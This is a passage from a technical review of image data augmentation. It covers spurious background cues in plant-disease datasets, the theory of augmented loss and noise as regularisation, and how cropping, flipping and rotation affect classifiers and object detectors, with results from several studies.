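Brightness changes act on the shade of the paper directly, but only within their range. Suppose the paper has a pixel value of 100 in every picture of one class and 200 in every picture of another. With brightness between 80% and 120%, the first class ranges from 80 to 120 and the second from 160 to 240. The ranges don't overlap, so the paper still gives away the class every time. In general, if brightness varies by a fraction r either way, a paper shade a and a lighter shade b stay completely distinguishable whenever

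b / a > (1 + r) / (1 − r)

For r = 0.2 the limit is 1.5. For the 25% in the shop-shelf recipe it is about 1.67.

Below the limit, the cue gets weaker but does not vanish. If the two shades are 100 and 120, the augmented ranges are 80 to 120 and 96 to 144. A model that assigns every shade up to 120 to the first class gets all of the first class right and half of the second, or 75% overall. Before augmentation, a model could have got 100%, and with no cue it would get 50%.

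Changing the brightness doesn't remove a colour cast, because it normally multiplies red, green and blue by the same factor. If the blue value of the paper is 10% higher than the red, it stays 10% higher until a value reaches the maximum of 255. Random colour shifts can hide the tint if they are larger than the differences between sessions. Converting to greyscale removes the tint completely, but it also discards colours that are symptoms, such as yellowing in leaves, and the greyscale networks of Mohanty and colleagues did slightly worse.

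Blur can't sharpen a soft picture, so a class with only soft photographs never appears in focus. Blurring every picture heavily enough to hide the difference in focus could also erase small spots. Swapping the background, as Molhi and colleagues did, removes the paper background but leaves the lighting and focus of the leaf unchanged. Several weak cues can also add up, so an augmentation recipe has to cover all of them at once.

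### Tests on photographs from elsewhere

Recent work has mostly tested PlantVillage models on PlantDoc, a collection of about 2,600 plant pictures with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained on PlantVillage with random crops, flips, rotation of up to 15 degrees and colour changes of up to 20% to simulate variation in the field. MobileNetV2, a network built for phones, scored 99.77% on PlantVillage and 28.57% on 252 PlantDoc images. Their own much smaller network scored 98.88% and 13.10%. They didn't repeat the test without augmentation, so the augmentation may have helped a little, but a large gap remained.

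The researchers also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks' answers. In the PlantDoc examples they show, over 80% of the influence lay outside the leaf, even in some images the network classified correctly. This is consistent with the networks having learned to use the background, but it rests on a few examples and on how the researchers drew the edge of each leaf.

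*Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the fall from PlantVillage to PlantDoc depends on the training images. A network trained on PlantVillage with crops, flips, rotation, colour changes and random greyscale had an F1 of 98.91 on PlantVillage and 11.46 on PlantDoc. The same design trained on PlantDoc's own images scored 57.37 on PlantDoc. About 42 points of the 87-point fall therefore remain even with the right kind of training images, either because the pictures are harder or because there are so few of them. The other 46 come from training on PlantVillage instead, through some combination of reliance on session cues and too little training on cluttered scenes, which the experiment can't separate.

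The drop varies a good deal between experiments. *ConvGeM-next*, a 2026 paper on another network design, reports 42.0% on PlantDoc after training on PlantVillage. Salman, Muhammad and Han (2025), in *Plant disease classification in the wild using vision transformers*, report 68% with a larger model that combines several specialised classifiers. PlantDoc also represents farm conditions imperfectly. According to *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026), most PlantDoc images come from the internet, some show laboratory scenes and many have watermarks. Salman and colleagues add that some labels are wrong and some pictures show several diseases.

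*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) is a larger comparison that combines public datasets covering 16 crops, rather than depending on PlantDoc alone, and marks each image as coming from a laboratory or a field. It trains the same models on different mixtures of these images and measures F1 on field photographs. ConvNeXt-Tiny is an image classifier, like ResNet-50, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an open vision-language model.

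| Training images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 4.3 | 6.3 | 24.6 |
| Field only | 73.2 | 78.8 | 73.8 |
| Both | 69.9 | 74.6 | 78.4 |

All three models scored above 94 on laboratory images when trained only on such images. On field photographs, the vision-language model's score dropped less than the two classifiers' scores, probably because its earlier training included far more varied pictures, but it still fell by about 70 points. Some classes come almost entirely from one setting, so part of the gap may be due to diseases that were rare in a model's training data. Adding laboratory images to the field training images didn't improve the two classifiers' results on field photographs.

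Adding field photographs can create a new spurious cue if only some classes get them. Noyan cites an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, in which 18 classes had only field photographs and 28 had only laboratory ones. A network could rule out many classes just by recognising whether a photograph was taken in the field or the laboratory. Before taking any photographs, he recommends listing the conditions that could vary, then either holding them constant across classes or varying them at random. For PlantVillage, that would have meant photographing several diseases in each session and returning to each disease on different days.

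## What augmentation changes in training

Random brightness changes can weaken a cue such as the shade of the paper behind a leaf and still leave it in the data. To see what augmentation can and can't do, it helps to look at the quantity that training minimises. Without augmentation, that is the average over the n training images of l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the loss on the model's answer f(xᵢ) for image xᵢ with label yᵢ. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, write out the version with augmentation. In the same letters as above, it is

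(1/n) × [ E l(f(t(x₁)), y₁) + … + E l(f(t(xₙ)), yₙ) ]

Here t is a random alteration, such as a rotation by some angle between −15 and 15 degrees, and t(x₁) is the altered image. E is the average over all the alterations the software could apply. The label stays the same.

Nobody can compute that average exactly for rotations, because there are infinitely many angles. Tools that store k altered copies of each image use the average over those copies instead:

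(1/(n × k)) × [ the sum of l(f(tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over every image i and copy j ]

Tools that draw a new alteration each time a picture is used come closer to the full average, since a model that goes through the dataset 200 times trains on 200 versions of each picture. In both cases, the versions of one picture together have its original weight of 1/n, so a rare kind of picture stays as rare as before.

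Researchers explain the benefit of augmentation in three ways: it supplies extra data, it teaches the model to ignore a change, and it penalises sensitivity to the input. The explanations overlap but have different limits.

### Extra data from the same photographs

A large network can memorise a small set of photographs, including accidental details such as a smudge in one corner. Augmentation makes this harder by changing each photograph slightly every time the network sees it. But altered copies of one photograph resemble each other far more than separate photographs do.

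Bouyahia and colleagues put bounds on the gap between a model's average loss in training and its expected loss on new images. The bound is easiest to read when there are only W possible models and G possible alterations. The gap is then at most

R × [ √(2D) + √(2 log W / n) + √(2 log G / k) ]

R measures how widely the loss can vary. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the original and augmented images. Going from 10 to 1,000 copies per photograph shrinks the last term to a tenth of its size, but only more photographs can reduce the middle term. So 1,000 photographs with 100 copies each are less useful than 100,000 different photographs.

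Stronger alterations increase D, but in the general version of the bound they also make the model depend less on any single photograph, which lowers the middle term. Bouyahia and colleagues conclude that moderate alterations work best. However, their "new images" come from the same distribution as the originals, so the result concerns in-distribution accuracy. If deployed cameras tilt more than those that took the training photographs, strong rotation could bring the training distribution closer to the deployment distribution even as D grows.

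### Learning to ignore a change

A model f is invariant to an alteration t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x, meaning that its answer stays the same when the image is altered. The augmented loss is low only if the model gets nearly every version of an image right, so training pushes it towards invariance, but only over the range of alterations used. A model trained on tilts of up to 15 degrees may or may not work at 40 degrees.

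Augmentation pushes a model to ignore a change just as strongly when the change alters the true label. Bouyahia and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a rotated 6 can pass for a 9. Suppose a dataset has equally many 6s and 9s, and the software turns half of all images upside down but keeps their labels. Half of the training images that look like a 9 are then upright 9s labeled 9, and the other half are upside-down 6s labeled 6. If the shapes match exactly, a model can only guess between the two labels, so its accuracy on these digits is 50%. A model trained without the rotation could have reached 100%.

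The same mistake is harder to notice when it affects fewer images. If the software turns only one image in four, 75% of the images that look like a 9 have the label 9. The model that minimises the loss still predicts "9" for these images, so its accuracy on upright digits doesn't fall, but it gives that prediction a probability of only 75%.

Real handwriting is a little less ambiguous, because many people write a 9 with a straight stem. Rotating digits by up to 15 degrees does not make their labels wrong, but large shifts can make a label wrong by pushing the object out of the frame.

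### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

For a simple model, it is possible to work out exactly what noise does to the loss. Take a linear model, whose answer is a weighted sum of the pixel values,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

and measure its loss by the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Now add Gaussian noise to the image: a random number eⱼ for each pixel, drawn independently, with average zero and variance s². The answer changes by c = w₁e₁ + … + w_d e_d, so the loss becomes

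(f(x) + c − y)² = (f(x) − y)² + 2c(f(x) − y) + c²

Average this over the noise. The middle term vanishes because c averages zero. Multiplying out c² gives squares such as w₁²e₁², which average w₁²s², and cross products such as 2w₁w₂e₁e₂, which average zero because the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in another. What remains is

average loss with noise = (f(x) − y)² + s² × (w₁² + … + w_d²)

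The sum in brackets is the squared length of the weight vector, so training on noisy images is the same, on average, as training on clean images with a penalty on large weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes image augmentation as an analogous method that surrounds each original image with a cloud of altered ones. *On Regularization Properties of Artificial Datasets for Deep Learning* (2019) credits Bishop (1995) with the general result that input noise acts as a penalty.

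For example, take an image of two pixels, both with value 1, whose correct answer is 2. Three models that all get it exactly right have very different penalties when s² is 0.25:

| Weights | Answer on the clean image | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 and −9 | 2 | 50.5 |

The derivation uses only the noise's average, variance and independence, so noise of either +0.5 or −0.5 gives the same result and is easy to check by hand. The model with weights 2 and 0 then outputs 3 or 1, so its squared error is always 1. The model with weights 1 and 1 outputs 3, 2, 2 or 1 with equal probability, so its squared error averages 0.5.

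Noise thus favours models that spread their reliance over several pixels that agree. It also introduces an error on the clean image, because the lowest total loss, about 0.44, comes from weights of 8/9 each, which give an output of 1.78 instead of 2.

The penalty makes no distinction between a real symptom and a spurious cue. Suppose that in photographs of one disease the paper is 10 levels lighter over 10,000 pixels, and that the disease makes spots 50 levels darker over 100 pixels. To shift its answer by 1, a linear model needs weights with a squared length of at least

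1 / (number of pixels × difference²)

The noise penalty is one millionth if the model uses the paper and four millionths if it uses the spots, because random changes to single pixels average out over a large area of paper.

For a neural network the result is only approximate. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) gives the derivation for small noise and a network that already fits its training data. The penalty is then proportional to s² times the squared length of the gradient, which measures how fast the network's answer changes as the pixels change. In a linear model the gradient is the weight vector.

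Most augmentation changes pixels together, and then the penalty is narrower. If the software adds the same random amount to every pixel, with variance s², the same steps as above give a penalty of

s² × (w₁ + … + w_d)²

A model with weights 1 and −1 incurs no penalty, because its output depends on the difference between the two pixels and not on their overall brightness. Jacobsen and colleagues make the related point that realistic data fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Independent noise mostly pushes an example off that surface, in directions that real variation doesn't take. Noise along the surface penalises only the model's sensitivity to changes along it. The team tested the idea on simple shapes such as spheres, so whether it helps with photographs is an open question.

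For small changes to an image, penalising sensitivity and teaching invariance are nearly the same thing. *Tied-Augment* (2023) describes a method that directly penalises differences between a network's internal features for two versions of an image. When one version is clean and the other slightly noisy, this penalty is approximately the gradient penalty. The approximation fails for large changes such as mirroring, so the gradient penalty can't explain everything augmentation does.

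### From nearby images to error under shift

None of these explanations covers a new camera or a new country. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (AAAI 2026), Yoo and Yoon try to address this with a four-step theory for any augmentation that preserves labels.

1. The augmentation must cover the neighbourhood of each image. There must be some distance within which every small change to the pixels has a chance of occurring.

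2. A small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. If a model multiplies its input by 2, an input of 3 gives 6. Raising the input to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising the multiplier to 2.2.

3. A model with zero loss on all the altered images therefore also keeps zero loss when its parameters shift a little. Researchers call such a setting a flat minimum, because the loss around it is level.

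4. Flatter minima give a tighter bound on the loss on target images, which may come from a different distribution.

Slightly simplified, the bound is

target loss < loss on altered training images + ½ Div + √( v log(N/v)/N + log(M/δ)/N )

N is the number of altered training images, v measures the model's flexibility, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. M is the number of small regions needed to cover all possible parameter settings. Flatter minima allow larger regions, so M falls and the last term of the bound shrinks.

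Augmentation cannot change the ½ Div term in Yoo and Yoon's bound, because they calculate it from the original training images. The term is the largest difference, over every possible kind of image, between how often that kind occurs in the training data and in the target data. If half-empty shelves make up 5% of the training photographs and 35% of the images in a new shop, ½ Div is at least 0.30. If the term were calculated from the augmented images instead, augmentation could reduce it, but only by producing images like those in the new shop. Producing images close to the old photographs may not do that.

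The last term is also too large for the bound to guarantee anything. M is the ratio of the parameter space's size to a region's radius, raised to the power of the number of parameters. With a million parameters, 50,000 images and a ratio of 10, the last term is at least 6.8. Doubling the radius lowers it to 5.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound indicates at most that flatness should help, not by how much.

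The mathematics also rests on strong assumptions. Yoo and Yoon assume that the network behaves almost linearly around its trained parameters and fits every altered image perfectly. They compare the least flat perfect solution with augmentation to the least flat perfect solution without it. Without augmentation, that solution is a network that is right on the exact training images and wrong on anything slightly different. Such a network can exist, but ordinary training does not necessarily produce it.

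### How well the tests fit

Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentation methods. AugMix blends altered copies of an image, RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations, and PixMix mixes in other pictures. DeepAugment and StyleAug use another network to change how the image looks. For each method, Yoo and Yoon measured the error on synthetic corruptions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the share of altered images that stayed within a set distance of the original.

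| Augmentation | Near the original, CIFAR-10 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Near the original, ImageNet | Error on corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | – | 69.4% |
| AugMix | 9.59% | 15.2% | 3.17% | 69.3% |
| RandAugment | 3.91% | 19.7% | 1.04% | 66.9% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 10.6% | 1.69% | 61.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 31.9% | 3.11% | 56.7% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 30.5% | 0.08% | 75.5% |

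The results broadly fit the theory. Of the five methods tested on CIFAR-10, only the three with a measurable share of nearby images greatly reduced the error. DeepAugment has almost no nearby images on CIFAR-10 but many on ImageNet, and it helped only on ImageNet. StyleAug has the fewest on both datasets and didn't help much on either.

The share of nearby images a method produces doesn't match how much it lowers error. On CIFAR-10, PixMix has a small fraction of AugMix's nearby images but a lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix has the most nearby images and was flatter than plain training on all three of Yoo and Yoon's measures, yet its error fell by only 0.03 points, though Yoo and Yoon trained each ImageNet network only once. Combining DeepAugment with StyleAug on CIFAR-10 reduced the error to 24.8%, although neither method produces nearby images there.

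The measure of nearness is also weak. For RandAugment on CIFAR-10, 0.64% of images fall within a distance of 0.01 and 0.65% within 0.1, which suggests that the software returned most of these nearby images almost unaltered. Training without augmentation would score 100% on this measure, though it covers no neighbourhood. The cut-offs differ too, at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. ImageNet pictures are usually seven times as wide and high as CIFAR-10's, which would justify a cut-off only about seven times as large, if the pixel values have the same scale.

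Flatness is also hard to measure reliably. On CIFAR-10, DeepAugment gave the flattest network by one measure but a sharper one than plain training by another.

Yoo and Yoon also tested adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to make a model fail. The stronger kind fooled every network more than 98% of the time, so those results aren't useful for comparing the methods. Under the weaker kind, AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 77.6% to 70.8%, while DeepAugment and StyleAug raised it to about 91%.

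The tests most relevant to real-world use appear only in an earlier version of the paper, a 2025 preprint. In it, Yoo and Yoon trained ResNet-50 on two collections of images in several styles. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in photographs, product pictures, clip art and paintings. The test images were in a style absent from training, and the scores are average accuracy over three runs.

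| Augmentation | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 68.2% |
| AugMix | 82.1% | 68.5% |
| RandAugment | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| PixMix | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| DeepAugment | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| StyleAug | 83.7% | 64.5% |

On OfficeHome, the best method gained 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and the other four did worse than no augmentation. PixMix, the best method on corrupted CIFAR-10, lost 4.5 points. StyleAug, which comes last in the theory's ranking, scored highest on PACS, probably because changing an image's style resembles the shift that PACS tests. DeepAugment was by far the worst on both PACS and OfficeHome, although it came second in producing nearby images on ImageNet. It may produce fewer on these two datasets, where Yoo and Yoon didn't measure nearness.

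These results are consistent with the bound, because ½ Div is large when the training images are photographs and the test images are sketches. For the same reason, the theory gives no reason to expect better accuracy under such a shift. The experiments that support it used corrupted and attacked copies of the original test images. In the two tests on images from a different source, how well an augmentation covered the neighbourhood of the training images did not predict whether it would help.

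## Cropping, flipping and rotating

General theories of augmentation don't reliably predict which alterations help on images from other sources, so the common ones need to be examined separately. Developers use geometric augmentation to make a model tolerate changes in an object's position, apparent size and orientation. The label must still be correct for the altered image, and how often it is depends on the object, its position in the frame and the other categories the model has to distinguish it from.

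### The random resized crop

Most recipes for training image classifiers include the random resized crop, which cuts a random rectangle out of the picture and resizes it to the model's input size. PyTorch's *RandomResizedCrop*, the documentation for a widely used version, gives the default ranges. RubyDoc.info's *TorchVision::Transforms::RandomResizedCrop* reproduces the code of a Ruby version. For a picture of width W and height H, the software takes these steps:

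1. Draw a share of the picture's area, s, with every value from 8% to 100% equally likely.
2. Draw an aspect ratio r, the width divided by the height, between 3/4 and 4/3. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so wide and tall rectangles are equally likely.
3. Calculate the width √(s × W × H × r) and the height √(s × W × H / r).
4. If the rectangle fits inside the picture, put it at a random position. If it doesn't, draw again, up to ten times, and then fall back on a central crop.
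5. Resize the rectangle to the input size, often 224 by 224 pixels.

If the software draws s = 25% and r = 4/3 for a 500 by 375 pixel photograph, the crop is 250 by 188 pixels. Resizing it to 224 by 224 makes everything about a tenth narrower and a fifth taller, so a round plate becomes an upright oval.

About half of all crops keep less than half of the picture, and about one in five keeps less than a quarter. In the smallest crops, an object covers 12.5 times as much of the input as it would in the whole picture and is about 3.5 times as wide. Over many passes through the dataset, the same dog appears large and small, on the left and on the right, and sometimes with only its head showing, always with the label "dog". This should teach the model to recognise objects at different sizes and positions, and when only part of them is visible.

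Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated these effects. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet with different parts of the random resized crop:

| Alteration in training | What varies | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 63.49% |
| Central crop of random size | size | 67.84% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random place | position | 67.93% |
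| Shift of up to 30% | position | 69.14% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then central crop of random size | both | 69.30% |
| Random resized crop | both | 70.05% |

Shifting the image alone gave most of the gain, and also changing its size added almost nothing. This is odd because networks like ResNet-18 search for the same patterns everywhere in an image and should already cope with shifts.

Bouchacourt and colleagues also measured how much shifting or zooming a picture changes a network's internal representation of it. Training with cropping and flipping made the network only slightly more tolerant of shifts and barely more tolerant of zooming. Most of its tolerance came from the variety in the original training photographs. Cropping may therefore help largely by making individual pictures harder to memorise.

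The mix of crop sizes matters as well as the range. When Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range at 8% to 100% but made most crops small, accuracy fell to 63.74%, about what the network scored with no augmentation. Small crops make objects look larger in training than in the test pictures. All these scores measure in-distribution accuracy, so they don't show whether cropping helps with a new camera.

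### When a crop loses the label

A crop makes the label wrong when it leaves out the object. If a crop keeps half the width and half the height of a picture, at a random position, it always includes the centre. A point one-tenth of the way in from the left edge is in only 20% of such crops, and so is a point one-tenth of the way down from the top. A small object one-tenth of the way in from both the left and top edges therefore appears in only 4% of the crops. The other 96% train the model to give the object's name to a piece of background.

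Cropping rarely produces wrong labels on ImageNet because of how people frame their photographs. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) scored each ImageNet category by how close its objects are to the middle of the picture and how much of the picture their bounding boxes fill. Most categories are strongly centred, and the average object fills about half of the picture. The same crop will produce far more wrong labels on street-camera frames, where a person may fill 1% of the picture.

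Categories also differ in how much of the object a model needs to see. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) tested six pretrained ImageNet networks on cropped pictures. On average across categories, the networks could still recognise objects until the crop contained less than about 30% of the picture. Some categories were still recognisable at 8%, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. The networks had probably trained on random crops, so these figures show what such networks can recognise, not what a person could.

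Cropping training images can raise a model's accuracy on one class while lowering it on another. In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) trained ResNet-50 repeatedly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale photographs of clothes, each time cutting a larger share off the width and height of every training picture. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crop removed 36% of the width and height, leaving 41% of the area. Accuracy on coats started at 86%, began to fall when the crop removed 10% of the width and height, and was close to zero at 43%. Part of a coat looks like part of a shirt or a dress, whereas a sandal has distinctive straps.

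That collapse also happened partly because Angelakis and Rass cropped every training picture by the same amount but tested on whole pictures. At high settings, no training picture showed a whole coat. Random resized cropping is less harsh because it includes some nearly whole pictures at every setting.

In object detection, a crop can't put an object's label on an empty background, because the software drops boxes that fall outside the crop. Boxes that the crop cuts through are harder to handle. If only a two-pixel-wide strip of a cereal packet remains, the software must either keep a box around something unrecognisable or delete the box, which trains the model to ignore a partly visible packet. The crop zoom of up to 20% in the shop-shelf recipe is fairly mild. If it cuts at most a fifth off the width and height, at least 64% of the frame remains and products look at most 1.25 times as wide.

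### Objects in the corner

Fatima and colleagues also tested what happens when objects are small or off-centre. They cut the object out of each ImageNet test picture along its bounding box and used a generative model to fill the hole with plausible background. They then shrank the object to 56, 84 or 112 pixels on each side and pasted it into the centre or top right corner of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The background came either from the object's own picture or from another picture chosen at random.

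They compared two versions of ResNet-50. The stronger training recipe used AutoAugment (automatically chosen combinations of colour and geometric changes), random erasing of patches, mixup (blending two pictures and their labels) and CutMix (pasting a patch of one picture into another). These are the results for objects of 84 pixels, which cover 14% of the picture:

| Test pictures | Baseline recipe | Stronger recipe |
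|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 76.13% | 80.33% |
| Centre, own background | 56.46% | 65.74% |
| Corner, own background | 52.47% | 58.48% |
| Centre, random background | 28.44% | 33.30% |
| Corner, random background | 27.37% | 20.01% |

The stronger recipe raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by four points but lowered it by seven in the hardest case. In that case, accuracy also fell from 7.03% to 4.49% for 56-pixel objects and from 46.57% to 36.40% for 112-pixel objects. On a random background, the baseline network was almost equally accurate with objects in the centre and in the corner, while the network trained with the stronger recipe was 13 points less accurate in the corner. Fatima and colleagues suggest that augmentation that ignores misleading backgrounds can emphasise them.

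The experiment doesn't show which alteration caused the damage. The stronger recipe mixes geometric changes with erasing and blending, and the two recipes may also differ in other ways, such as training length. Fatima and colleagues' description of the baseline as trained without augmentation is doubtful. ResNet-50 networks trained with random crops usually score about 77% on ImageNet, and ResNet-18 lost more than six points without random crops. The baseline scored 76.13%, so it probably used crops and flips. If so, the comparison shows the effect of adding further methods to crops and flips.

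The test pictures are also artificial, with a rectangular patch pasted on an unrelated scene. The stronger recipe helped when corner objects appeared on their own backgrounds, which is closer to real photographs. For the baseline network, object size mattered more than position. Its accuracy on objects in the corner of a random background rose from 7% to 47% as the object grew from 56 to 112 pixels.

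Training on similar pictures fixes much of the problem. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of every combination of size, position and background, and it scored 69.96% on the 84-pixel corner objects with random backgrounds. But they made the training and test pictures in the same way, so the score doesn't show how well the network would handle real photographs of small, off-centre objects.

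### Flips

A left-right flip mirrors the picture and is usually applied with a probability of one half. A pixel in column x of a picture of width W moves to column W − 1 − x. Nothing leaves the frame and no object changes size, so a flip discards no information. A model that has seen both versions should recognise a car whichever way it faces. Flips also remove any left-right bias. If every shopping basket in the training set stood on the left of its picture, about half would stand on the right after flipping.

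Flipping gives only two versions of each image, so it adds less variety than cropping. It makes labels wrong when they distinguish left from right, as with arrows or gloves.

Flipping also mirrors any writing in the image. The shop-shelf model only has to find products, so a jar with a mirrored label is still a valid example, but a model that has to distinguish brands would train partly on lettering that never appears in a shop. Upside-down flips suit pictures without a natural upright position, such as tissue under a microscope, but not shop shelves, where bottles stand upright.

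### Rotation and blank corners

The software rotates each picture by a random angle within a chosen range. For each pixel of the new picture, it finds the matching point in the original and blends the pixels around that point. Small rotations should help a model handle photos taken with a tilted camera.

Pixels near the corners of the new picture correspond to points outside the original, so the software has to fill them, often with black. For a square picture and an angle of θ, the blank share is

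1 − 2 / (1 + cos θ + sin θ)

Rotating a picture by 15 degrees, the limit in the shop-shelf recipe, leaves about 10% of the frame blank. The software can avoid this by enlarging the picture until it fills the corners, but the required zoom of cos θ + sin θ, or 1.22 at 15 degrees, pushes a third of the original picture out of the frame.

The blank corners left by rotation are usually harmless if they appear equally often in every category. If a developer rotates only the pictures of a rare category to get more of them, the blank corners become a spurious cue for that category.

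The natural amount of rotation also depends on the category. Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for changes that make two images of the same ImageNet category more similar in the representations of a network trained without augmentation. Rotation worked well for materials such as velvet and wool, which have no upright position. When they considered only geometric changes, leaving the image unchanged worked best for 64% of categories.

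### Rotation and loose boxes

Rotation causes a further problem for object detectors, because bounding boxes have upright sides. After rotating a picture, the software needs a new upright box around the object, but the dataset records only the old box and not the object's outline. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, found that most software rotated the old box itself and drew an upright box around its four corners. If the old box has width w and height h, the new one measures

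width = w cos θ + h sin θ
height = w sin θ + h cos θ

This box always contains the whole object but is often too big. For example, rotating a picture by 15 degrees turns a bottle's 100 by 300 pixel box into one of 174 by 316 pixels, with 1.8 times the area. If the bottle is roughly oval, a tight box would be only 124 by 291 pixels. On a tightly packed shelf, the loose boxes of two neighbouring bottles share about two-fifths of their area, so the labels train the detector to include part of the next bottle.

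Kalra and colleagues looked for the shape that gives the most accurate box on average when nobody knows the object's outline. They generated random outlines that touch all four sides of a box, rotated them, and searched for the shape whose box overlapped best with theirs. The answer was the ellipse that fits inside the original box, which gives

width = √(w² cos² θ + h² sin² θ)
height = √(w² sin² θ + h² cos² θ)

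They also changed the training loss to tolerate less precise boxes. Detection researchers measure the overlap between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For pictures rotated by between 10 and 45 degrees, the modified training stops correcting the position of a predicted box once its overlap with the label reaches 50%, because the label itself is uncertain. At smaller angles, it requires a closer match.

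They trained detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects, and rotated the training pictures by random angles, mostly under 15 degrees. Then they tested the detectors on rotated copies of COCO's test pictures, with exact boxes from the recorded outlines. The scores are average precision:

| Boxes for rotated training pictures | Upright | 10 degrees | 20 degrees | 30 degrees |
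|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the rotated old box | 35.20 | 28.37 | 22.34 | 18.47 |
| Around an ellipse | 38.21 | 36.83 | 33.59 | 29.95 |
| Around an ellipse, with the forgiving loss | 39.33 | 38.31 | 36.00 | 32.72 |

The tests on four other datasets used only upright pictures. Rotation with loose boxes scored worse than no rotation on all four, and the drop was largest, from 48.53 to 37.49, for transparent objects in a bin. Rotation with the ellipse and the forgiving loss scored 0.5 to 1.8 points better than no rotation on all four. Rotating the training pictures was useful in itself, but the loose boxes more than cancelled the benefit.

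The ellipse is a compromise that doesn't suit every product. A carton seen from the front fills its box to the corners, so the loose box fits it exactly, while the ellipse cuts its corners off. A developer with both cartons and bottles would do better to outline some of the products and check the boxes against the outlines. The shop-shelf recipe allows rotations of up to 15 degrees, but Kalra and colleagues mention that the fast.ai course recommends no more than 3, because larger angles make the boxes too loose.

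### Training on one change at a time

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested whether training on one geometric change helps with others. They cut one object out of each of a set of COCO images and rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved it. A network filled in the hole, and the rest of the scene stayed the same. Five existing detectors kept on average 57% of their usual score when the object was rotated, 81% when it was shrunk and 94% when it was moved. Enlarging the object raised the score by 5%.

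They then trained YOLO26M, a recent fast detector, several times on COCO's 118,000 training pictures plus about 11,000 altered ones, using one kind of alteration each time. The scores below are relative to accuracy on unaltered pictures, so 1 means no loss:

| Alteration added in training | Test: shrunk | Test: enlarged | Test: turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 1.098 | 0.594 |
| Shrunk objects | 0.935 | 1.015 | 0.619 |
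| Enlarged objects | 0.822 | 1.071 | 0.635 |
| Turned objects | 0.831 | 1.057 | 0.823 |
| Moved objects | 0.842 | 1.059 | 0.655 |

Training on rotated objects raised the score for rotated objects from 0.594 to 0.823, while training on any of the other three alterations raised it to 0.655 at most. Training on shrunken objects likewise helped with shrunken objects more than the other alterations did. Enlarged objects were already easier to detect than the originals, and training on them didn't help further.

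The rotation score is weak evidence of how models handle slightly tilted cameras. Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated objects by 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees but kept the scene upright, so the test includes nothing like a camera tilt of 5 or 10 degrees. The score is the area under a curve of accuracy against severity. With the angle as the measure of severity, upside-down objects get 40% of the weight and the 45-degree turn gets 10%.

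The score may also leave out false alarms. On unaltered pictures, each version's accuracy and its average number of missed objects per picture add up to exactly 1, as they would if accuracy were the share of target objects the detector found. All the versions with added alterations scored 1.1 to 2.7 points higher on unaltered pictures than the one without, but they also produced 22–36% more boxes per picture. A detector that draws more boxes will find more objects, so some of that gain may have come with extra false alarms.

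Zlotnikov and colleagues also report how much each version of the detector improved on the changes it had not trained on. They average four tests for each version but all five for the plain detector, including the hardest, in which they replaced the background. This makes the detector trained on new backgrounds look 11.3 points better than the plain one. When both are averaged over the same four tests, the difference is 0.7 points (0.879 against 0.872). For the four geometric alterations, the corrected differences lie between −1.4 and +1.4 points. Training on one change therefore gave almost no protection against the others.

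### Categories that lose accuracy

An augmentation that raises average accuracy can still lower it for some categories. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained five networks with the random resized crop and five without, and compared them in all 25 pairings. On average, 12.3% of ImageNet's categories did worse with cropping, and some lost as much as 22 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so a single picture changes a category's accuracy by two points, and some of the small losses are probably due to chance.

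Balestriero and colleagues reduced that uncertainty by training 20 networks for each setting. They varied the minimum crop size from 100% of the picture (no cropping) down to 8%. As cropping became stronger, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose, but its accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

The losses can carry over to other tasks. The same team reused the ImageNet networks on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species, and trained only a new final layer. For one species, an extreme case picked from thousands, accuracy was 70% with a network trained without random crops and 30% with one trained with them.

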